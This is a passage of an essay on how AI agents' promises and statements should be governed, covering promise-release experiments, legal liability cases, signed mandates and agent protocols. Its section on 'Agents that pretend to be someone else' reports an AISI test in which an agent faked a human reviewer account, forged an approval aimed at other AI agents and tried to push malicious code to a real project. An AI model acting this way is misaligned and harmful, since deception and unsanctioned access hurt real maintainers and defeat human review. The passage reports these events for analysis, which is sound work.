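The tests also include second-hand reports and factual claims. If a colleague writes that Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask her. The colleague needs no standing to report that Maple is closed on Friday, because anyone may supply evidence, but the assistant should check the claim before giving up on the booking.

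The 1,440 episodes combine fifteen situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, and a short or long wait before the condition is met. In half of them, the operator has also given the assistant a one-paragraph policy. Under that policy, only the requester or someone the requester names may cancel a request, a manager has no such power by default, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester.

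Wei and colleagues used a quarter of the episodes for development and report results on the other 1,080. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage without the policy, then the percentage with it. The "wrongly dropped" column counts promises that the assistant abandoned, without asking the creditor, after a direct cancellation or a hint from someone with no standing. Without a policy it is unclear whether a manager may cancel, so the first figures in that column and in the last column exclude managers' direct cancellations and hints.

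| Model | Carried out after a valid release | Wrongly dropped | Dropped although nobody cancelled | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 8 / 6 | 32 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 8 / 6 | 36 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 64 / 67 | 25 / 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 31 / 25 | 35 / 63 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 36 / 28 | 29 / 49 |
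| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 17 / 17 | 50 / 81 |

The smaller models often did what the creditor had told them not to do. Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor itself had directly cancelled it. Typically it acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few messages later when the agenda was final. Llama, by contrast, dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone had, so it seems mostly to have forgotten them.

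The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from people with no standing to cancel. When a colleague without standing directly cancelled a promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. When the manager cancelled, the figures were 97% and 100%. Rank mattered more when the message was vague. When the manager hinted that the room might not be necessary, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs, compared with 22% when a colleague did. It checked with the creditor for 89% of second-hand reports from a colleague but never for those from the manager.

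In a statistical analysis of all six models together, the odds that the assistant would drop the promise were almost six times as high when the speaker had standing, but less than twice as high when the speaker outranked the creditor. The models therefore respond to standing, but far from reliably.

A bystander could also revive a promise that the creditor had cancelled. When a colleague wrote "go ahead with it after all", five of the six models obeyed in 67% to 100% of runs without the policy, while gpt-6.1-sol obeyed in 8%. Most of those five acted at once, without waiting for the agenda.

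### A rule and a record

The policy greatly reduced wrongful drops by the larger models. It did little to stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna did so more often with the policy than without it. To find out why, Wei and colleagues gave the models different correct information in runs without the policy. One sentence explaining that a promise belongs to the person who received it cut Qwen3.8-27B's wrongful drops from 64% to 37%, and a note identifying the creditor cut them to 10%.

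That note had an unwelcome effect on other models. Gemma carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, probably because the note still listed a commitment to Alice as open after she had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the release, the figure fell to 32%. An agent needs to know both who may release a promise and whether that person has done so.

Nobody gives a deployed agent correct notes, so Wei and colleagues also had five of the models keep and update their own ledger of promises during the conversation. Without the policy, the ledger almost stopped the models from carrying out released promises. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 6% of runs, down from 67% without the ledger. But the ledger made the models more likely to act on releases from people without standing. They recorded these messages as valid releases in 42% to 85% of runs, then acted on what they had written. With both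 the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna was fully correct in 83% of runs, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

These results support the institutional view fairly well. A prose policy works like a small institution in which only certain people have the power to release someone from a promise, and the ledger is its official record, but neither was enough alone. AMELI supplies both from outside the agent and would reject a release from the wrong sender before the agent saw it, but Wei and colleagues did not test such a mediator. Their chats were also artificial, since every message except the assistant's was scripted and only the creditor ever answered the assistant's questions about the promise.

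### Agents that pretend to be someone else

Everyone in those tests was who they appeared to be. Rules that depend on roles are much weaker if an agent can falsely claim a role.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents try to solve security challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

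In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent could propose a change, but a maintainer of the project had to accept it. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the agent tried to persuade the maintainer by creating a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the change. It timed the endorsement to look independent, then publicly thanked the second account for its "independent verification". It also left a fake bot message telling other AI agents that the change had already been approved.

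The false endorsement exploited the role of reviewer, which is useful only if the reviewer is someone other than the author. An electronic institution can forbid an agent to review its own change, but to apply the rule it must know that the two accounts belong to one agent. The fake approval was a false report of an institutional fact, which is simpler to guard against because an agent can check the change's official status instead of relying on messages about it.

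The maintainer refused the change, with help from a bystander. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, a 24-year-old student named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and the agent used its second account to discredit him. Demir had no official role in deciding on the change, but his warning was true, and an institution that ignored everyone without a role would have missed it. The distinction Wei and colleagues draw is useful here, because a person needs standing to release a promise but not to report a fact.

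AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the intended solution appear impossible. The incident shows that an agent can invent identities without being told to deceive anyone, but AISI cannot yet say how likely this is elsewhere, including in ordinary use, or when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

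### Writing the rules and vouching for the speakers

Whoever writes an institution's rules gains power over everyone else. If the seller designed the price scene, it could leave out the buyer's right to confirm by Wednesday or add an edge that lets the seller withdraw at any time. The buyer could read the rules and stay away, but that would help little if every supplier used similar ones. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the problem of alignment from the design of agents to the design of institutions. They also note that the best graph differs from one field to another, so designers cannot use one set of rules everywhere.

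Somebody must also vouch for the participants. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) proposes identifying a person together with a lasting record of that person's commitments, because individual agents come and go. Each agent carries a signed credential that limits what it may represent to outsiders. A buyer's agent, for example, might show a credential that lets it confirm orders up to $5,000 but not give up a price guarantee. If the agent tried to give up the guarantee, the seller could reject the attempt without asking the buyer.

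A credential of this kind would stop an agent from exceeding its appointment, but not a person from running several identities. Liu concedes that nothing prevents this and relies on incentives. Reputation does not transfer between identities, so anyone who uses several has to build up trust for each. This should discourage a supplier that wants to stay in business, but it would have done little to deter the agent on GitHub, which needed its second account for only a few hours. Liu has a working version of only the part that coordinates one person's own agents, and the arrangements between strangers remain a proposal.

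### Two sets of rules for one message

The hardest case for this view is an open network that nobody controls. Arcos and colleagues limit their claims to agents willing to follow a common, explicit set of conventions. This is reasonable inside one marketplace, because the owner can refuse entry to agents that do not accept the rules. But the buyer and seller may use different systems and communicate by email. Liu starts from the assumption that the two sides share no platform.

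The two sides can still create a small institution by contract. In Liu's design, each side keeps its own ledger, and both must sign before certain important changes take effect. That works well for companies that trade regularly. For a single purchase, negotiating the rules may take longer than negotiating the price, and the agents would already need a convention for deciding when they had agreed on the rules.

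Without a shared contract, the same message can create different facts on each side. Suppose the buyer's agent writes "confirmed" for a $5,000 purchase. In the seller's system, a confirmation from any registered agent counts as an order. In the buyer's company, an order above $3,000 exists only after a finance officer has signed it. The seller's records show a binding sale, while the buyer's show an unapproved request. Each side has applied its own rules correctly, and neither set includes a rule for deciding which one prevails.

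## The view that the principal answers for what the agent says

On the fifth view, rules about agents' speech should make the principal answer for its agent's words as if they were its own. Courts would do the same if the buyer's and the seller's systems disagreed about whether "confirmed" made a sale. A judge who found for the seller would order the buyer's company to pay, not its agent. A software agent has no money for damages and can't be shamed into being more careful, whereas its principal has both money and a reputation.

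If the seller answers for what its agent says, the buyer does not have to find out what the agent believed or whether the seller told it to quote that price. She needs to know whom the agent speaks for and whether that party can pay. The seller has a reason to constrain the agent and can decide how. It might connect the agent to live stock data, limit the prices it can quote, or go back to using human staff. Unlike the other views, which each give the agent a rule to follow, this one lets whoever pays for the mistakes choose the rule.

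### Whether a language model can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give a philosophical reason for holding someone other than the agent responsible for what it says. They argue that a speaker must meet two requirements to be capable of assertion. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to be true or informative. The speaker must also be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word fails the first requirement. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model further trained to give correct answers or keep to the evidence may meet the first requirement, but they argue that it still fails the second.

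Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanction. Hearers must track how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Buyers can easily track how often the seller's agent is wrong, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which a poor rating is bad for the model, because it has no interests. They suggest that it would probably need to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

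Their example is a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The device responds to criticism, but it seems odd to call this a sanction, or to call its readings assertions. A sales agent that the seller retrains after complaints is in much the same position, whereas the seller is penalized by losing customers.

Butlin and Viebahn's view depends heavily on the third condition, but they do not fully explain what interests are. People can also assert things without caring about their own credibility. For example, a swindler who is about to leave town can still lie to a buyer. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a bad reputation is the kind of thing that can hurt him, even if he has arranged to escape it this time.

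Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different reason for denying that current models can assert. In his model case of assertion, a cooperative speaker passes on knowledge. Such a speaker respects the hearer, in the sense of giving proper weight to what the hearer is trying to find out. If language models had this respect, we would owe them respect in return, and Almotahari thinks we do not. A human seller who cares nothing for the buyer can still assert, because he is capable of this respect.

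### Speaking through a proxy

If the agent cannot assert that 40 units are in stock, the seller may be asserting it through the agent. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. The philosophers Green and Michel discuss a police department whose software issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the software writes, so the fines come from the department.

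Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, and the assertion belongs to whoever supplied the script. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes his own assertions about what his principal believes, and others can sanction him if he gets that wrong. A web page that displays a number from the stock database clearly resembles the script-reader. An agent built on a language model composes its own sentences, so it resembles the spokesman, but on Butlin and Viebahn's account it cannot be one because it cannot make assertions.

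Williams and Bayne object that if chatbots are mere conduits, the proxy account leaves out how much they do beyond relaying a message. If they are spokesmen, its defenders have to show that chatbots meet the requirements the account was meant to avoid. The objection is less serious for a rule-maker than it looks. A company that lets software send invoices answers for totals that no employee has read, and it can answer for sentences in the same way, however the software is best described.

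Their other objection, which matters more in practice, is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious principal. If the buyer asks one whether $5,000 is a fair price, nobody has endorsed the answer in advance. The seller's agent does have a principal, because the seller put it there to deal with customers. A rule based on proxies should therefore require anyone who deploys an agent to identify themselves to the people it addresses and to endorse what it says in advance. The rule cannot help someone who does not know there is a principal, such as the GitHub maintainer who dealt with a test agent presenting itself as an independent human reviewer.

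### Whether proxies leave a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". One of his examples is an office elevator that learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned, so it seems unjust to blame the manufacturer, and there is nobody else to blame.

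Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that speech creates its own kind of responsibility gap. Someone who makes a promise owes it to a particular person, who can complain in a way that strangers cannot. Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a household assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. Its owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device still has things to learn. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible when someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks. But he does not think Amazon owes the owner an apology whenever Alexa is wrong about the weather, and Alexa does not seem able to owe her one either. He concludes that we must either widen our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that they do not really speak, and he finds the first option more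 attractive.

Löhr's argument is most convincing when an agent speaks to its own principal. If the buyer's agent wrongly tells her that no other supplier is cheaper, the proxy view gives her little recourse, because the agent speaks for her. She may have a claim against the company that sold her the agent, but perhaps only if the product was defective or the company had made promises about it.

The gap is much smaller between the buyer and the seller. The seller chose to put a learning program in front of customers, and the seller can owe her the promised price whether or not it could have predicted the promise. People who guarantee a friend's loan also accept liability for conduct they do not control. The seller owes the debt to this buyer in particular, so the debt has the direction that Löhr thinks is missing. A rule-maker can close most of the gap by refusing to accept "it is still learning"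 as an excuse towards outsiders. Löhr's own proposal would be harder to follow, because someone would have to decide what a responsible chatbot could do for the buyer beyond apologising.

Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". When a toddler answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!", it is not clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She understands some of what she says and responds to some corrections, and the abilities that make up full assertion develop gradually. Current chatbots also have some of these abilities in part. Unlike the self-cleaning thermometer, they can defend, explain and withdraw a claim.

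This may well be the most accurate description of the agent, but a court can't use it to decide whether the seller owes the buyer $500. Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a promise to some degree, and a judge who has to decide a case will probably doubt it too. A rule-maker can still use the idea by dividing the duties between the agent and the seller. The agent's designer could require it to explain and withdraw claims, in line with the view based on reasons, while the seller remains liable for loss.

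Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that an AI's output can justify a belief only if a human being vouches for it. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting a claim means taking responsibility for justifying it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can learn from the squawk, as from a measuring instrument, but the parrot has not testified to anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. They regard "the machine said so" as an excuse, not a justification, when the person who vouched for a claim later has to defend it.

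They also warn that vouching can be unjust. If the seller prints a clerk's name under every message the agent sends, the clerk becomes responsible for claims he never saw and could not have checked. The person who vouches needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, even if he cannot explain how it works. A long record of reliable results may be enough if his peers respect his judgement. The rule-maker should therefore make sure the liable party has the authority and the means to test the agent. In the sales thread, this suggests holding the company and whoever runs its software liable.

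Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, would describe the buyer as playing a useful game of make-believe. On his account, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but people can learn from them by treating the chatbot as a character who speaks. Even if this is right, it changes little about liability, because a shop answers for a faulty scale even though the scale asserts nothing.

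### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. According to MobileSyrup's *Air Canada has to pay for mistake made by chatbot*, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that a reduced bereavement fare could apply up to three months after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused his application for a partial refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also linked to the bereavement travel page.

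Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, lists five points Moffatt had to prove to win damages for negligent misrepresentation. The table applies them to the false stock figure.

| What the customer must show | Moffatt's case | The buyer told of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was providing a service to a consumer | Likely, since the seller is dealing with a customer |
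| An untrue or misleading statement | He could not claim the fare after travelling | There were only 25 units |
| Negligence | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Depends on whether it was careless to use last night's record |
| Reasonable reliance | He had no reason to check one part of the site against another | Likely, unless something had made her doubt the figure |
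| Loss | He would not have flown at the last minute at full fare | She cancelled another order and has to pay more to replace it |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

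The decision is less of a landmark for AI than many readers thought. Sookman added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the airline had not built the chatbot with AI. For decades, courts had also treated computers as their owners' tools. In State Farm v. Bockhorst, a 1972 US case, the court remarked that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and required an insurer to honour a policy renewal that its computer had made.

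A seller can also avoid liability for negligence by showing that it took reasonable care. Sookman notes that Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully, so the wrong answer was not negligent. If that argument succeeded, the customer would bear the loss although he had done nothing wrong. A rule-maker who wants the principal to answer for every false statement would need a stricter rule than the one in Moffatt.

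A company may also try to disclaim responsibility. Air Canada did not appear to rely on any website terms that did so, although Sookman observes that such terms are common. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court in 2025 rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. Its reasons included that OpenAI had warned that the model could be wrong and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A seller would find it harder to use such a warning, because it wants customers to act on its agent's stock figures.

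Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### Contracts that no person has read

Moffatt recovered money because a statement was false, but a buyer whose agent accepts a price offered by the seller's agent will want to enforce a contract. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14 (*Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something that she is free to refuse to do and has reason to know will complete the deal.

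Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed, but it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. A court would still have to decide whether "we hold the price" was an offer, and what "confirm" meant. Other sections of the Act help attribute a message to a person by treating an electronic agent as the tool of whoever uses it. If a computer orders goods whenever stocks run low, its owner is the buyer.

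The Act also protects people who make a mistake. If the human buyer types 400 instead of 40 and the seller's agent gives her no chance to correct the number, she can cancel the order. To do so, she must tell the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as reasonably instructed, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this protection by contract, so the seller has good reason to build in a confirmation step. The protection does not cover mistakes by the seller's agent. If the agent writes $500 instead of $5,000, the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors. Under that law, the result often depends on what the other side knew.

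In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. The software bought ether for them from B2C2's program at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

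Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for times when the program lacked market data, and he had not been planning to exploit anyone's mistake. The majority upheld the trades, so Quoine had breached its contract by reversing them. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error.

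The majority emphasised that the programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The price could therefore be traced to a decision by the programmer. If a buyer's agent built on a language model accepts the $500 price, its developers never thought about this sale, and a court would learn almost nothing from their state of mind. The court could still answer Mance's question, because a reasonable buyer would notice that a $5,000 order had become 90% cheaper.

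The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such systems in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without human review or intervention, and says it may be non-deterministic. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the person who uses the system answers for its actions, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. Under these rules, the seller would probably be held to a price of $4,500 but could escape one of $500.

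Two companies that trade regularly could settle such questions in their own contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms written for the European Law Institute (ELI). The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025, but it had not approved this draft, dated 28 May 2026.

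### An unauthorised discount

Suppose the seller privately tells its agent to give no discounts, and the agent offers the buyer the goods for $4,500 anyway. A first-time buyer has no contract with the seller saying who may change a price, but in common-law countries she could rely on the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an agent's words bind the principal if the other party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

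| Situation | Does the offer bind the seller? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller uses the agent to negotiate prices on its website | Probably | A 10% discount is normal for someone in that job |
| The buyer has read a notice that only the sales manager can change prices | Probably not | She knows that the agent lacks authority |
| The agent offers the goods for $50 | Probably not | A reasonable buyer would suspect a mistake |
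| A stranger's program poses as the seller's agent | No, unless the seller helped to create the impression | The seller did nothing to suggest that it spoke for him |
| The agent falsely writes "my manager has approved this" | Unclear | Agents cannot normally create their own authority, but the seller displays the message on its own site |

In the first case, the private instruction does not help the seller, and a software agent costs it more than a human one would. An employee who ignores his instructions may in principle have to compensate his employer, but a program cannot, so the seller loses the $500 unless it can recover the money under its contract with the software's supplier.

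The same reasoning applies to the buyer's agent. The buyer appointed it only to confirm orders, so if it writes "no need to hold the price", the seller would be wise to check with her. But if she had let it change terms on several earlier orders without objecting, the seller could more reasonably assume that she had allowed it to do so again.

Apparent authority was designed for human agents, and in law a program is usually a tool. A court might therefore skip the question of authority and treat the $4,500 offer as the seller's own message, as the tribunal did with the Air Canada chatbot. Both approaches give the same result for a believable discount, but they may treat the notice differently. Under apparent authority, the notice shows that the agent had no power to offer the discount. If the offer is the seller's own message, the buyer could argue that the seller changed its mind about the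 notice.

### Signed mandates

With apparent authority, neither side can be sure in advance what a judge will consider reasonable. A signed mandate lets them check part of the answer before the sale. It is a digital document in which the principal states what an agent may do, and the principal signs it cryptographically with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered even one figure in the document.

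Google announced such a scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, an intent mandate records what the user wants and her limits, and a cart mandate records the exact goods and price. A payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. A user who is present approves the cart herself. If she will be away, she signs the intent mandate beforehand, and the agent can buy when the mandate's conditions are met.

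Suppose the human buyer signs a mandate m that lets her agent order up to 40 units from this seller for at most $5,000 by Friday. Let σ be her signature and pk her public key. The seller's software can accept an order if:

`Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 ∧ units ≤ 40 ∧ total ≤ $5,000 ∧ date ≤ Friday`

An order for $5,200 fails this check, even if the agent claims to have permission. If the buyer later denies having authorised a valid order, the seller can produce the mandate and the signature. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a security procedure of this kind can help show that a message was a particular person's act. The signed mandate resembles the signed credential in Liu's proposal, but it covers one purchase instead of an agent's general powers.

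Signatures can also protect the seller from its own agent. In Google's design, the merchant signs the cart to confirm that it will supply the goods at the stated price. The seller could keep the signing key in a separate program that refuses to sign below the sales manager's minimum price. The agent could still write "$4,500", but it could not produce a signed cart at that price. If the seller tells customers that only signed offers count, a buyer who relies on an unsigned discount will find it harder to argue that she acted reasonably.

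A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. A thief may have stolen it, or the buyer may have approved a screen that she did not read. She may also have withdrawn the mandate since signing, so the seller needs a way to find out. The mandate also does not show that the agent spent her money well. Every condition in the formula can hold even if a dishonest product page persuades the agent to buy poor goods for $4,999.

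The mandate also doesn't show whether the seller's claims are true. Both signatures can be valid even if there are only 25 units in the warehouse. The signatures help the buyer prove what the seller agreed to deliver, but who bears the loss still depends on the law or a contract. Some limits are also hard to turn into a formula. If the buyer authorises her agent to buy from "a reliable supplier", her signature proves that she approved those words, but a program can't check whether a supplier is reliable as easily as it can check a price.

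## Whether agents should speak freely or in fixed message types

To enforce a rule against promising a price without the sales manager's approval, somebody has to decide which of the agent's messages are promises. If the agent must label every message with a type, it makes that decision itself, and a program can read the label. If it writes "we hold the price at $5,000 until Friday" in ordinary English, the reader has to work out whether that is a promise, and the seller may later deny that it was.

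On the other hand, free text lets an agent say things that no designer foresaw. Suppose a leak in the warehouse soaks half the boxes. The seller's agent can write "the packaging is damaged but the goods are dry, so would you take them for $4,600 after an inspection?" With fixed messages, it could say this only if a designer had already supplied terms for damaged packaging and inspections. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems built from several language models, describes the older agent languages as badly suited to open-ended tasks because their vocabularies are limited and their parsers are brittle. Free text also lets people take part, since the human buyer and the warehouse manager can answer an English sentence, but few people would write a message in KQML.

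### Why the early standards did not spread

KQML's designers expected users to extend it. *Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) explains that a community of agents could add message types if its members agreed on what the new types meant, and that an agent could handle as few as one or two of the standard types. Developers used this freedom and produced many dialects. After eight years of use, different implementations generally could not exchange messages.

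Even messages that looked equivalent could differ in meaning. Labrou and Finin's formal definition of KQML's *tell* allows an agent to tell another something only if it knows that the other wants to know. FIPA's *inform* has no such condition, so the seller's agent could volunteer its stock figure with *inform* but not with *tell*. A *tell* is meant to let the buyer know that the agent believes there are 40 units, while an *inform* is meant to make her believe it herself. Labrou and colleagues concluded that exact translation between the two languages was impossible in general. They added that the difference would hardly be noticed by many programmers, who followed their own intuitive understanding of each message type.

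KQML's dialects have been blamed mainly on a lack of motivation, since research groups gained nothing by making their systems work with one another's. KQML also had no official body to settle on one specification. Both problems could affect any standard, so they are weak evidence against fixed types. A stronger objection is that KQML agents became notorious for sending almost everything as some variant of *tell*. Fixed types are of little use for enforcing a rule on promises if programmers can label every message with the least demanding type.

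FIPA's language had an official body behind it, unlike KQML. Several platforms, including JADE, adopted the language, but it never won the commercial support its makers expected, and the Swiss organisation behind it dissolved in 2005. Labrou and colleagues had foreseen some of the difficulties. Programmers had no standard service for registering an agent or finding others, so every project built its own, and both languages had developed separately from Web standards. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also points to the work of maintaining ontologies, the formal vocabularies that agents need to understand the content of each other's messages.

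Missing registration services would have held back a free-text standard as well. The effort that ontologies require is a better objection, but it applies more to fixing a message's content than to fixing its force, because an agent can attach the label "offer" to an English sentence. Fixed formats have also lasted in routine business. Liu notes that standards for electronic trade between companies introduced signed receipts decades ago, so that a sender can prove a message arrived. The history is therefore strong evidence against a single formal language for every conversation, but only weak evidence against a few message types for common dealings such as orders and price offers.

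### What today's protocols specify

Three current protocols take different approaches. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents from different makers, and it transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June. Ecma International, a standards body, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025 as five standards and a technical report.

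| Protocol | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent connects to a tool, learns what it does and calls it with structured data | Whether the result commits anyone to anything |
| A2A | "Agent Cards" describing what each agent can do, signed credentials, and eight states for a task | Whether a message sent during the task is a promise |
| NLIP | An exchange of text, images or video, which each side's model translates into its own terms | Whether the two translations match |

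Recent work on these protocols has focused on keeping exchanges going when connections fail. Liu reports that MCP's 2026 revision lets any copy of a server handle any request, because the server no longer has to keep track of the connection. A2A stores a task's state on the server, so an agent that loses its connection can reconnect to the task later.

Suppose the buyer's agent uses A2A to ask for a price on 40 units, and the seller's agent returns $5,000. The task's state shows how far the work has got, but not whether the seller must still honour the price on Thursday. Signed credentials can help the buyer establish who sent the figure, which matters if she later wants to hold the seller liable, but signing an ambiguous message doesn't clarify what the seller committed to.

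Yuan and colleagues examined 18 protocols and found that most had increasingly mature support for delivering messages and checking their format, but offered little for clarifying a request or verifying that both sides understood it the same way. In their example, a human travel agent asked to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask which Springfield. A language model can ask too, but the protocols have no built-in procedure for it. Developers write their own into prompts and custom code, so a seller's agent might check what "confirm" means while a buyer's agent guesses.

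NLIP goes furthest towards free text. It doesn't need a shared ontology, which was one of the burdens of FIPA's language, and the two sides can even use different versions of their vocabularies. But the seller's model might translate "we hold the price" as a report of the current price while the buyer's model translates it as a firm offer, and neither side would see the other's translation. Models do sometimes interpret the same announcement differently.

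### Recovering the type from free text

If agents write freely, another model could label their messages afterwards. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this on conversations from a text version of the game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks and try to vote out the impostors. The impostors kill crewmates and try to avoid detection. Milkowski and Weninger ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, played every role. At each meeting, the surviving players spoke in three rounds and then voted. Google's Gemini sorted the 34,882 utterances into Searle's five classes.

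| Class | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Directives | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Assertives | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Commissives and expressives together | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Declarations | None | None |

So at most about 70 of the utterances were promises. Milkowski and Weninger had expected few, because nothing in the game makes a promise binding. A sales thread would probably contain many more.

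The labels are less certain than these percentages suggest. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 72% of them. Gemini agreed with the human labels equally often, so Milkowski and Weninger considered it good enough to label the rest. But when they ran it three times on the full set, it gave the same label every time for only 40.9% of utterances. If it had called 98% of utterances directives in every run, the three runs would have agreed on at least 94%. With agreement at 40.9%, at least one run must have put roughly a fifth or more of the utterances into other classes. Milkowski and Weninger regard the labels as consistent enough for overall totals, but this much variation makes even the totals doubtful. A rule on promises applies to individual messages, so enforcing it would require more than totals.

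Some of the disagreement probably arises because one utterance can do two things at once, and a single label cannot record both. "I saw Red in Storage right before the report" is the study's example of an assertion, but in a meeting about whom to eject, it is also a call to vote against Red. Likewise, "40 units are in stock" can be both a statement and an invitation to buy.

Promises are also hard to detect when they are rare. Suppose exactly 70 of the 34,882 utterances were promises, and a classifier caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 350 false alarms, so five out of six flagged utterances would not be promises. The share of false alarms would be lower in a sales thread, where promises are more common, and detecting only promises is easier than sorting utterances into five classes.

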